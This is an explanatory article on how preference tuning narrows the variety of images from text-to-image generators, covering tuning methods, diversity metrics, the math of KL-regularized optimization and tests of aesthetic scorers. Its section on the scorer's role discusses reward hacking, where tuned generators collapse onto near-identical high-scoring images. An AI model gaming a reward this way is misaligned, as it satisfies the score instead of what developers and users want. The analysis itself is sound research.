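# Diversity loss in preference-tuned image and video generators

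## How image generators are tuned to human preferences and how variety is measured

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture; text-to-video generators turn a prompt into a short clip. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. Many developers then add a second round of training, called preference tuning, so that the generator produces what people rate highly, or what a model of people's ratings scores highly. Tuned generators get better ratings but tend to make fewer kinds of pictures. In bad cases, nearly every image for a prompt is a variation on one composition, which researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse. The generator before tuning is the base model, and the generator with altered weights is the tuned model. Researchers usually compare the two to measure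 what tuning changed.

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) illustrate the loss of variety with a single prompt, "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic". They first generated six images from six random seeds with SDXL, an openly available image generator. The prompt doesn't specify a pose or setting, and both vary from image to image. They then used the same prompt and seeds with a copy of SDXL tuned to raise PickScore, a score that a model trained on people's choices assigns to an image. The new images score high, but their poses and backgrounds no longer vary. Because both sets used the same seeds, chance differences between seeds can't explain the change.

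### From noise to an image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from an array of random numbers, called the initial noise, and removing noise step by step. To train one, developers mix a known amount of random noise into a real image and have the network predict that noise from the mixture and the caption. During generation, the network estimates the noise in the current array at each step. The sampler subtracts this estimate to get a guess at the finished image, then mixes the guess with a smaller share of noise to make the array for the next step. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older relative of SDXL. Both models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

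Most samplers add guidance. The network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them as (1 + w) × (estimate with prompt) − w × (estimate without), which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. A larger w ties the image more closely to the prompt but usually reduces variety, so two models sampled at different guidance settings will differ in variety for reasons unrelated to tuning.

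Many newer generators use flow models, which also turn noise into images but do so in a slightly different way. Training draws a straight line from a noise array x₀ to an image x₁, with points xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ along it, and the network learns the velocity x₁ − x₀ at each point (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*). The sampler then follows the learned velocity from noise to image in small steps. These steps add no randomness, so all the variety among images for the same prompt comes from the initial noise.

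Early and late denoising steps have different effects. Jena and colleagues illustrate this with training data of just a few images. Adding noise pulls the images toward a common center and blurs them, so at high noise levels they overlap and a given noisy array could have come from any of them. Steps taken there determine which image the sample will end up near. At low noise levels the images are separate again, and the remaining steps only refine the sample. In a toy version with two clusters of numbers, around −1 and +1, they sampled repeatedly from a single very noisy point and reached both clusters. Samples from a lightly noised point stayed in the nearest cluster. For real pictures, Liu and colleagues describe early steps as setting global structure and late steps as refining detail. So when a tuned model stops varying the pose, its early steps have changed, whereas a uniform glossy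 finish could come from changes to the late steps alone.

### The scorers

A scorer is a model that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns one number representing human preference or beauty. Papers call it a reward model, and four of them appear often.

The LAION aesthetic predictor was trained to rate images from 1 to 10. Its only input is the image, so a lovely picture of a cat gets a high score even if the prompt was for a bus.

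ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) family take both an image and its prompt as input, and were trained on human comparisons between images. *ImageReward* (2023) used 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset of users' choices. According to Clark and colleagues, both PickScore and HPSv2, the widely used second version of HPS, learned from human judgments between pairs of diffusion-generated images for the same prompt. Both are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space so that matching ones lie close together. Scorers are usually trained by treating the difference between two images' scores as the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other, and adjusting the scorer until those odds fit the recorded choices.

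Scorers trained on the large preference datasets predict human preferences only loosely. Jena and colleagues put their best validation accuracy at 65–70%, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the error presumably comes from disagreement among people, which a single score per image can't represent. These scorers also can't measure variety, because they rate each image separately. Six identical images of an astronaut would score the same as six different ones of equal quality.

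### Three ways of tuning

Reward fine-tuning changes the generator's weights so that its outputs score higher. If the scorer is a neural network, the most direct method is to treat generator and scorer as one computation, calculate how a small change in each generator weight would change the score (the gradient), and adjust the weights to raise it. Clark and colleagues call their version DRaFT. Passing the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps takes a lot of memory and can make the gradient explode, so they also tried passing it through only the last K steps (DRaFT-K), and found that K = 1 gave the best trade-off between score and computation. ReFL, the method published with ImageReward, stops sampling at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there in a single step, and passes the gradient back from the score of that prediction.

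Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised scores on the LAION predictor more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning method, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. They also report that the methods they compared improved the images at first, but later produced very similar images with high scores.

Jena and colleagues used DRaFT with K = 1 throughout, so the gradient that produced the uniform astronauts passed through only the last sampling step, which should matter least for pose. The poses probably lost variety anyway because all steps share the same weights, so an update computed at the last step also changes the early ones.

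Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so it also works with scorers that have no usable gradient, such as a program that counts objects. DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats each denoising step as a partly random decision. It samples images, scores the finished ones, and raises the probability of the random choices that led to high scores. This takes many more samples than using a scorer's gradient. On the animal prompts, DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4 on the LAION scale.

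GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, came to image generators from language models. For one prompt the generator makes a group of G images, which get the scores r₁ to r_G. Each image's advantage, meaning how strongly training should reinforce it, is its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If four images score 20, 21, 22 and 23, the mean is 21.5, the standard deviation is about 1.12, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely, with a cap on how much a single update can change their likelihood. Scores of 21.35, 21.45, 21.55 and 21.65 would give the same advantages. Because of the division by the standard deviation, gaps of a tenth of a point affect training as much as gaps of a full point, even when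 differences that small may be noise.

Sampling from a flow model involves no random choices, so GRPO initially has nothing to reinforce. Flow-GRPO, which a survey by Liu and colleagues describes as the first successful use of GRPO on image generators, adds a little noise at each training step and corrects the velocity so that the samples still follow the original path on average. DanceGRPO is a closely related method. Standard Flow-GRPO applies the finished image's advantage equally to every step that produced it. Liu and colleagues criticize this for diluting the training signal. It also means that when an image scores well for its finish, training reinforces its layout too. The survey counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025, so a large share of recent evidence on lost variety concerns some form of GRPO.

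Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains without a scorer. Diffusion-DPO, from Wallace and colleagues, uses stored pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the tuned model's likelihood of the preferred image relative to the rejected one, compared with the base model. DPO learns from a fixed set of images that people compared, whereas DRaFT and GRPO keep sampling from the generator as it changes and can raise the score by producing kinds of images that no person has judged.

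### Three kinds of variety

Researchers use "diversity" to mean several things, and a tuned model can lose one kind and keep another. Within-prompt diversity is how much images differ when the same prompt is run repeatedly with different noise. Breadth across prompts is the range of styles, layouts, tones and faces a model can produce when prompts ask for them, such as a crude woodcut, a badly lit snapshot, or a subject at the edge of the frame. Demographic variety is the spread of apparent gender, ethnicity, age and body type among the people depicted when the prompt doesn't specify them.

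A model that drew the same woodcut for every woodcut prompt and the same snapshot for every snapshot prompt would have excellent breadth but no within-prompt diversity. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) found something close to this in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, which compared images from one generator at a weak and a strong guidance setting (1.5 and 4). The generator works from the 1,000 category labels of the ImageNet photo collection, so a label serves as the prompt. Strong guidance made the images within each category more alike according to every image encoder they tried, but it increased the variety of the pooled images according to nearly every encoder. Stein and colleagues explain that the pooled figure mostly reflects how different the categories are from one another. Differences between categories are only a rough stand-in for breadth, and the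 study varied guidance, not preference tuning. Still, pooling a tuned model's images over many prompts could hide a loss of diversity within each prompt.

A set of images can also lack demographic variety while having the other two kinds. A hundred portraits could differ in pose, lighting, clothing and background, yet all show slim women in their twenties. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) note that some researchers define diversity by the representation of attributes like gender and race. They distinguish this from their own definition, which is variety in any attribute the user specifies.

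### Distances between images, and what averages hide

Most measures of within-prompt diversity start from the distance between two images. Comparing pixels works badly, since shifting a picture slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel and hardly anything a viewer would notice. LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced, compares the internal activations of an image-recognition network:

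d(x, x′) = Σₗ meanₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − y′ₗₚ)‖²

Here y and y′ are the two images' normalized activations, l runs over the network's layers, p runs over positions in the image, and w gives the weight of each feature. Zhang and colleagues used 484,000 human judgments to calibrate and test the measure. People judged patches of 64 × 64 pixels, a size chosen to focus attention on low-level similarities such as blur, noise and color. LPIPS therefore also focuses on low-level features, so a set of images showing astronauts in one pose against different background textures can get a fairly high score.

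DreamSim fits the astronaut case better. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built 20,000 triplets of generated images, each with a reference and two variants that share a subject but differ in things like pose, viewpoint, color or number of items. They asked people which variant was closer to the reference, then adjusted an ensemble of three large vision networks to match the answers. The DreamSim distance is one minus the cosine similarity between two images' representations in that ensemble. It matches people's choices on 96% of the triplets and is sensitive to layout and color, although foreground objects and content affect it most.

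Even a good distance measure combines many kinds of similarity into one number. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a basic obstacle to any single measure of similarity, since a red circle resembles a red square in color but a blue circle in shape. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses the problem by collecting judgments about a named aspect, such as lighting, object pose or background. A measure of that kind could show which sort of variety a tuned model had lost.

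To measure the variety of a whole set, papers usually average the distance over all pairs of images made for one prompt. This average is easy to compute but fairly coarse. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on data where they separately controlled the number of groups in a set, how evenly the items spread over them, and how far apart the groups lie. Several alternatives beat average pairwise distance on all three. The tests used text and simulated data, so the exact ranking may not carry over to images, but the average has a mathematical weakness that does: it changes little when a set already has many groups. For a set split evenly into m completely different groups, the chance that two random picks differ is 1 − 1/m. Going from 2 groups to 4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from 10 to 20 raises it only from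 0.90 to 0.95, so a model that lost half of its 20 compositions would lower the average only slightly.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's measure avoids this by counting. The Vendi score of a set is the effective number of different images in it. For n images, choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical images and 0 for completely different ones, put the similarities of all pairs into an n × n table K, divide it by n, and take the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. These are non-negative and sum to 1, so they behave like the shares of different species in a population, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

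Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ), counting 0 · log 0 as 0

If four images are completely different, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the eigenvalues of K/4 are all ¼, the entropy is log 4, and the score is 4. If they form two different pairs of identical images, K consists of two 2 × 2 blocks of ones with zeros elsewhere, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2. If all four are identical, K is all ones, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 1, the entropy is 0, and the score is 1. The score also depends on how evenly the images are divided among distinct kinds. Three identical images and one completely different one give nonzero eigenvalues of ¾ and ¼ and a score of about 1.75, compared with 2 for an even split.

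Vendi scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same encoder and the same number of images. Real images are never completely different, and the score depends on how similar the encoder rates them. If every pair among four images has a similarity of 0.5, the score is about 2.9. If another encoder gives every pair 0.9, the same images score about 1.4. The score also can't exceed the number of images. The useful figure is the ratio of the tuned model's score to the base model's, with the encoder and sample size held fixed. Friedman and Dieng add that the score should be used alongside a measure of quality; a broken generator that produced varied but meaningless images could score very well.

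The choice of encoder affects which parts of an image influence a variety score, as well as the score's scale. Stein and colleagues compared how different encoders affect the Fréchet distance, a measure of the gap between two sets of images. With Inception, the object-recognition network that much of the field still uses by default, the image regions that most influenced the distance in portraits were mostly outside the face. Variety measured with Inception could therefore stay the same while the faces became more alike. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2, a network trained without labels, because it captures an image's overall structure as well as its main objects.

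### Comparing the tuned model with its base

Other measures need a reference set. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, define recall as the share of reference images that the generator could plausibly have made. They turn every image into a point in a network's feature space and draw a sphere around each generated point, reaching to its kth nearest generated neighbor (k = 3 in their experiments). Recall is the fraction of reference points that fall inside at least one sphere. Precision is the fraction of generated images that look like reference images, computed the same way with the two sets swapped. In their tests, a face generator restricted to safe, similar outputs got high precision and low recall, as expected.

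The original reference sets held real photographs. In work on tuning, the base model's images can take their place, and recall then measures how much of the base model's range the tuned model still covers. Jena and colleagues did this with 40 prompts and 50 images per prompt. With this substitution, recall can drop even when the images vary as much as before. If tuning gives every image a warmer palette and a softer background, for example, the generated points all shift in the same direction and the base model's points fall outside the spheres.

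The Fréchet inception distance (FID) has the same trouble in a form that is easy to compute. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to measure the quality of images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. It summarizes each set of images by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of their Inception features and measures the distance between the two summaries:

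FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The first term grows when the average image changes, and the second grows when the spread changes. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the base model has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three different tuned models would then have an FID of 0.25: one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which has changed its style but lost no variety; one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, which has kept its style but lost half its spread; and one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, which has kept its style and gained spread.

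The FID between two real sets of images can combine a shift in the mean with both losses and gains in variance. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) took the FID of 14.6 between images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and split it into contributions from different directions in feature space. The largest contribution, 24% of the total, was mostly a shift of the mean toward simpler pictures with one subject. Along the next direction, a blend of brightness, weather and indoor versus outdoor scenes, the means agreed, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. Along the third, which related to food, they had 1.16 times the variance. Tuning toward a preference score is supposed to change the style, so FID against the base model will rise even when tuning works as intended, and the rise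 alone is not evidence of lost variety.

Jena and colleagues propose a spectral distance for this reason. It ignores the means, lines up the main directions of variation in the two sets, and adds up the squared differences in the amount of variation along them, so a uniform change of style doesn't affect the result. However, squaring the differences means that a gain in spread counts the same as a loss. And because the method rotates one set to match the other, a tuned model that replaced all its variety of pose with an equal amount of variety in background would appear unchanged. Reporting the Vendi scores of the base and tuned models for each prompt at least shows whether variety rose or fell.

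## Why maximizing a score narrows what a generator produces

Reward fine-tuning reduces variety for two reasons. The distribution of images with the highest average score is usually very narrow, and training can lose rare kinds of images. The first reason follows from a few lines of algebra and applies even when the scorer matches human taste perfectly.

### The best possible tuned model

For one prompt, a generator amounts to a probability distribution over images. Let p₀(x) be the chance that the base model produces image x, and p(x) the tuned model's chance. Reward fine-tuning raises the average score, often with a charge for moving away from the base model:

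J(p) = Σₓ p(x) r(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here r(x) is the score. KL(p ‖ p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the tuned model's images. It is zero when the two models match and grows as the tuned model concentrates on images that the base model rarely makes. The weight β sets the strength of this penalty.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the distribution that maximizes J. It is

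p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logs and rearrange to get r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective in place of r(x) cancels the p₀ terms and leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when p = p*.

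The formula is much older than image generators. Physicists call it a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

For any two images a and b, the constant Z drops out:

p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

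A difference in score therefore becomes a ratio of probabilities, and at small β even a small difference produces a large ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanation of lost variety on this effect and gives β = 0.001 as an example of a low setting. At that value, a gap of 0.01 in score multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

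If one image has the highest score and the base model can produce it, then as β approaches zero, the exponent for every other image goes to minus infinity. The probability of each of those images relative to the top image therefore goes to zero, and in the limit the tuned model makes the top image every time. A distribution with all its probability at one point is called a Dirac delta, hence the title of the paper by Liu, Li and colleagues.

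### An example with three looks

Suppose a prompt produces images in three looks. The base model makes snapshots 50% of the time, studio portraits 30% and glossy illustrations 20%, and their scores are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively. The table shows the formula's results at three penalty strengths. The effective number of looks is the exponential of the entropy, as in the Vendi score, treating the three looks as completely different.

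| | Snapshots | Studio portraits | Glossy illustrations | Effective number of looks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.80 | 0.735 |
| β = 0.1 | 32.5% | 32.2% | 35.3% | 3.00 | 0.751 |
| β = 0.02 | 1.5% | 10.8% | 87.7% | 1.52 | 0.793 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 1.06 | 0.799 |

Mild tuning raises variety here because the look with the highest score is also the rarest, but strong tuning then eliminates that variety. If the scores were reversed, with snapshots at 0.80 and illustrations at 0.70, the effective number would already fall to 2.32 at β = 0.1. So whether mild tuning raises or lowers variety depends on whether the scorer gives higher scores to what the base model makes often.

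Lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 adds only about 0.006 to the average score but nearly eliminates the studio portraits. The same formula applies to the individual images within each look, so the variety of poses and backgrounds shrinks too.

### How training loses rare looks

Training may not arrive at p*, and one reason is that it can run out of examples. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO are on-policy, which means that they learn from images the current model has just made. Liu, Li and colleagues write the resulting update as an average over those images of

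∇ log p(x) · [r(x) − β log(p(x)/p₀(x))]

where ∇ log p(x) is the change in the weights that makes image x more likely. The r(x) term makes high-scoring images more common. The second term pushes back, by favoring images that the tuned model makes less often than the base model did. Both terms need the image to turn up in a sample.

In the last row of the table, a snapshot turns up about once in 8,900 images, or about once every 550 groups of 16. The penalty's push-back on that image is fairly large, at 8.4β. But if snapshots became half as common, the push-back on each would rise only to 9.1β, so the total push-back shrinks toward zero as snapshots get rarer. Once they stop appearing, neither the score nor the penalty can bring them back.

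That argument is about finished images, and it probably overstates the problem for diffusion and flow models. These models always start from fresh noise, so training continues to sample noise arrays that the base model would have turned into snapshots. The usual KL penalty compares the tuned model's predictions with the base model's at every denoising step, including the first, so it should still discourage the tuned model somewhat from departing from the base model on those arrays, however rare finished snapshots become.

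The penalty is weak at those early steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiverseGRPO* that the penalty's formula divides the squared difference between the two predictions by the variance of the noise that training adds, and that this variance is largest early on. They also generated images that shared part of the denoising process and measured their similarity with DreamSim. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety.

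*DiverseGRPO* also contains a second argument, in which looks disappear even if training never runs out of examples. Divide the images for a prompt into modes, such as different compositions or kinds of lighting. Let wₖ be the share of mode k, r̄ₖ its average score, and r̄ the average over all the images. The paper models training as

dwₖ/dt = wₖ (r̄ₖ − r̄)

Modes that score above the current average grow, and the rest shrink. This raises the average, so a mode that started above it can end up below. In the example, studio portraits score 0.75 against an initial average of 0.735, so they grow at first, then shrink once the average passes 0.75. In the end, only the mode with the highest average score is left.

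In the solution to this equation, each mode's share after time t is proportional to its starting share times exp(r̄ₖ t). This is the earlier formula with β = 1/t, so the rows of the table also describe training with no penalty, stopped at times 10, 50 and 100 in the equation's units. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a penalty, at least in this model of training. The model leaves out the changes that tuning makes to the images within each mode, which can change the modes' average scores and their order.

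In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) get a more severe result from a different update rule. They give each possible outcome one adjustable number, convert the numbers to probabilities with the softmax function, and follow the gradient of the average score. An outcome's number changes at a rate equal to its advantage (its score minus the average) multiplied by its current probability, so when two outcomes have the same advantage, the more common one gets a larger update.

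In a hypothetical example, illustrations score 0.80 for a prompt but make up only 2% of outputs, while portraits score 0.75 and make up 60%, and snapshots score 0.70 and make up 38%. The average score is 0.732. Each style's update is its share of outputs times the difference between its score and the average, which gives 0.60 × 0.018 = 0.0108 for portraits and 0.02 × 0.068 = 0.0014 for illustrations, about an eighth as large. With exact updates, illustrations would still overtake portraits eventually, but a real run learns from limited samples and could stop producing illustrations before that happens.

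The two models of training also differ when two looks have equal scores. The *DiverseGRPO* equation keeps their ratio fixed, whereas under Sinha and colleagues' rule the ratio grows in favor of the more common look as long as some worse look keeps the average score down. In a toy test on a grid with four equally good regions, Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. Their other tests used language models and models that generate molecules. An image generator won't follow either equation exactly, because all looks share the same weights, so an update for one look changes the others too.

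### Is the scorer to blame?

Clark and colleagues call the near-identical images from their aesthetic tuning reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. They write that this "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". If they are right, the way to fix the problem is to build a better scorer.

Jena and colleagues disagree, and offer a proof that reward hacking is unavoidable whatever the scorer. The proof uses calculus, but the idea is simple. Without a penalty, the objective is just the average score, which is highest only when every image the model makes has the top score. So if only one image has the top score, the model that maximizes the objective makes that image and nothing else. The proof makes no assumption about the tuning method. Jena and colleagues include DPO among the methods it covers, but that seems too broad, since DPO's training formula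 is derived from the objective with a KL penalty.

Clark and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by applying dropout to the aesthetic scorer, switching off a random part of the network each time it ran. Even with a dropout rate of 95%, the generator ended up making nearly the same image over and over. Jena and colleagues explain that each image still has a fixed average score over many random dropout patterns. Training on the noisy scores maximizes that average, which amounts to a new scorer with its own highest-scoring image.

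This explanation is convincing, but the experiment doesn't show which of the two views is right. A scorer with 95% of its units switched off is different from the original but hardly better, so someone who blamed collapse on bad scorers would also have expected it here.

A better test is to imagine a flawless scorer. Suppose 51% of people prefer the illustration and 49% prefer the snapshot. The scorer would rate the illustration slightly higher, and a generator tuned hard enough on that score would make only illustrations. Almost half of the people would always get the look they like less. Jena and colleagues therefore have the stronger case that a better scorer of single images would not be enough. Still, the scorer determines which look scores highest and how far apart the scores are, and therefore how much variety a given amount of tuning removes.

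### How far the proof applies to real tuning

The proof allows the tuned model to be any distribution, while a real network can represent only some of them. This limit does little to prevent collapse, which was still severe when Jena and colleagues trained only LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original network unchanged.

Limited capacity may also reduce diversity across prompts. The proof treats each prompt separately, and each prompt has its own top image, so a generator with unlimited capacity could lose all diversity within each prompt and still keep its breadth across prompts. Real generators use the same weights for all prompts. Clark and colleagues found that a model tuned only on their 45 animal prompts applied its new style to other subjects. After a longer training run on many more prompts, the tuned model sometimes made detailed images when the prompt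 called for a simpler style. The proof doesn't predict this loss of breadth, which could come from the shared weights or from a scorer that gives high scores to the same finish whatever the prompt.

The proof also assumes no KL penalty, and the theoretical papers seem to contradict each other on whether adding one prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, because exp(r/β) is never zero, so every option the base model could produce keeps some probability. GX-Chen and colleagues derive collapse from the same formula. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. At β = 0.01, the snapshots in the example keep a nonzero share, but it is only one image in 8,900, so few users would ever see one.

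*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that, for language models, the best option's share approaches 100% as the gap between the best and second-best scores grows relative to β. In the example, the gap is 5 times β when β = 0.01, and illustrations already have a 99% share.

Ties are the remaining exception. If several images share the highest score, a model that varies among them has the same average score as one that always produces the same image. Jena and colleagues allow for this, but assume that the scorer isn't flat at its maximum. Exact ties must be rare for a neural scorer, whose outputs have many decimal places. Near-ties are surely common, but GRPO magnifies the small gaps between them by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

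A pass-or-fail scorer, such as a program that checks whether the image contains three cats, does produce exact ties. Even then, training with a KL penalty doesn't make the passing images more varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that when such training converges, outputs with equal scores keep the proportions they had in the base model. If the base model made ten passing snapshots for each passing illustration, the tuned model will too. GX-Chen and colleagues note that lowering β doesn't change this.

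The theory doesn't predict how fast variety falls in an actual run. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. A β of 0.01 is a weak penalty if the scores of different looks differ by 0.05, but a very strong one if they differ by 0.0005. The effect also depends on the generator. Jena and colleagues got their best images at a KL weight of 10 with SDXL and 0.1 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The theory also can't predict which looks will remain, because that depends on how the scorer ranks them and on whether the base model makes them often enough for training to find them.

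## Tests of what aesthetic and preference scorers reward

Researchers can test which looks a scorer favors by having it score selected images, without tuning a generator. If the prompt is only "a dog on a beach", a scorer that reflects average taste should rate a sharp, well-lit photograph above a murky one, because most people would choose the sharp one. A lower score for the murky image is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the scorer, but it is stronger evidence if the prompt asked for a murky image.

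### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so tests of it can only show which images it scores highly regardless of the prompt. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran it on two art collections and counted the images that scored at least 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached that score. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but no African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian art. Taylor and colleagues note that part of this gap may arise because the predictor scores flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects.

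Their second collection, WikiArt, avoids most of that problem because it consists of visual art, mainly by western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, 208 reached 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí did. None of 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

Taylor and colleagues also traced the sources of the predictor's training data. About 60% of the images were photographs from an English-language contest site, with roughly 200 votes each. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by volunteers from AI art communities, and 18 volunteers rated the remaining 6%. The typical image in both smaller sets had a single rating. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and chose its design and mix of data largely by his own taste.

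The contest votes may partly explain why the predictor gives pleasant scenes higher scores. Voters judged each photograph against a theme, and photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor was trained on these votes as if they were absolute ratings, so it may have learned to score gloomy subjects lower. Voters also disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but training used only the average vote, which hides that some people loved them.

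### Prompts for unattractive pictures

The main test of scorers that do take the prompt into account comes from Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, first posted in December 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They started with 300 captions from COCO. They also collected descriptions of bad ratings on 12 visual qualities, including lighting, color and detail, from the labeling guidelines of another scorer, VisionReward. For each caption, they drew two to four of these descriptions at random. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (it takes images and text as input and writes text), combined them with the caption into a prompt for a deliberately unattractive or unconventional picture.

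Guo and colleagues used generators to make one image from the plain caption and another from the new prompt. They then scored both images against the new prompt to test whether each scorer gave the better-fitting image the higher score. They used Qwen3-VL to label which image fitted better, and left out pairs labeled as ties. Comparing these labels with human judgments gave a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

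One prompt asked for poor lighting, noise and no background detail. HPSv3, the 2025 version of HPS, gave 0.17 to the image that matched the prompt and 11.56 to the clean image that did not. The table shows how often each model picked the better match over the whole set. Like CLIP, BLIP matches images to captions, and neither has had preference training.

| Model | Whose choices it learned from | Picked the better match |
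|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | None | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | None | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Users of image generators | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | Users of image generators | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Hired raters | 76.2% |
| MPS | Hired raters | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Hired raters | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Mostly hired raters | 38.1% |

The results for BLIP and CLIP show that the prompts were not too complicated for small models. But the percentages can mislead, because the published figures imply that the unconventional image was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. A scorer that always favored ugly images would therefore have done very well. AUROC is less sensitive to this imbalance and gives 0.5 for guessing. BLIP gets 0.89, PickScore 0.71, HPSv2.1 0.53 and HPSv3 0.39, so HPSv3 does worse than guessing even by this measure.

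A critic could also object that the prompts ask for defects, which few users want. Guo and colleagues reply that, of their 12 qualities, only clarity could involve a technical flaw, and that photographers also use blur on purpose. This is only partly convincing because some of the prompts ask for broken objects or melted shapes, and a random combination of faults doesn't much resemble an artist's request.

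Their test of emotions is less open to this objection, because a sad face is not a defect. They edited a happy face to look sad, angry or afraid. On their conference poster, Guo and colleagues report that HPSv3 gave the happy version 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the fearful one 10.6. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 picked the angry face over the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 70% for HPSv2 and 96% for BLIP. The editing may have slightly lowered the quality of the negative faces, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all of it, since HPSv2 did much better on the same task.

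### Famous paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while conventionally attractive AI images can reach about 10 to 15. Ordinary images from Google's Nano Banana generator averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so both paintings scored more than two standard deviations below that average. About 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS art dataset also scored well below AI images, and some scorers rated them below even the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

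These scores are weaker evidence than the prompt tests because most of the scorers were trained only on AI-generated images. HPSv3 was also trained on photographs, but its makers put little emphasis on traditional painting. A low score for a Munch may therefore reflect the scarcity of paintings in the training data more than a penalty for distorted figures. Guo and colleagues answer that the cause doesn't matter, because low scores will steer generators away from such pictures either way. Their point about the consequences is fair, but it means no longer using the paintings as evidence of the scorers' aesthetic preferences.

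### Raters and their instructions

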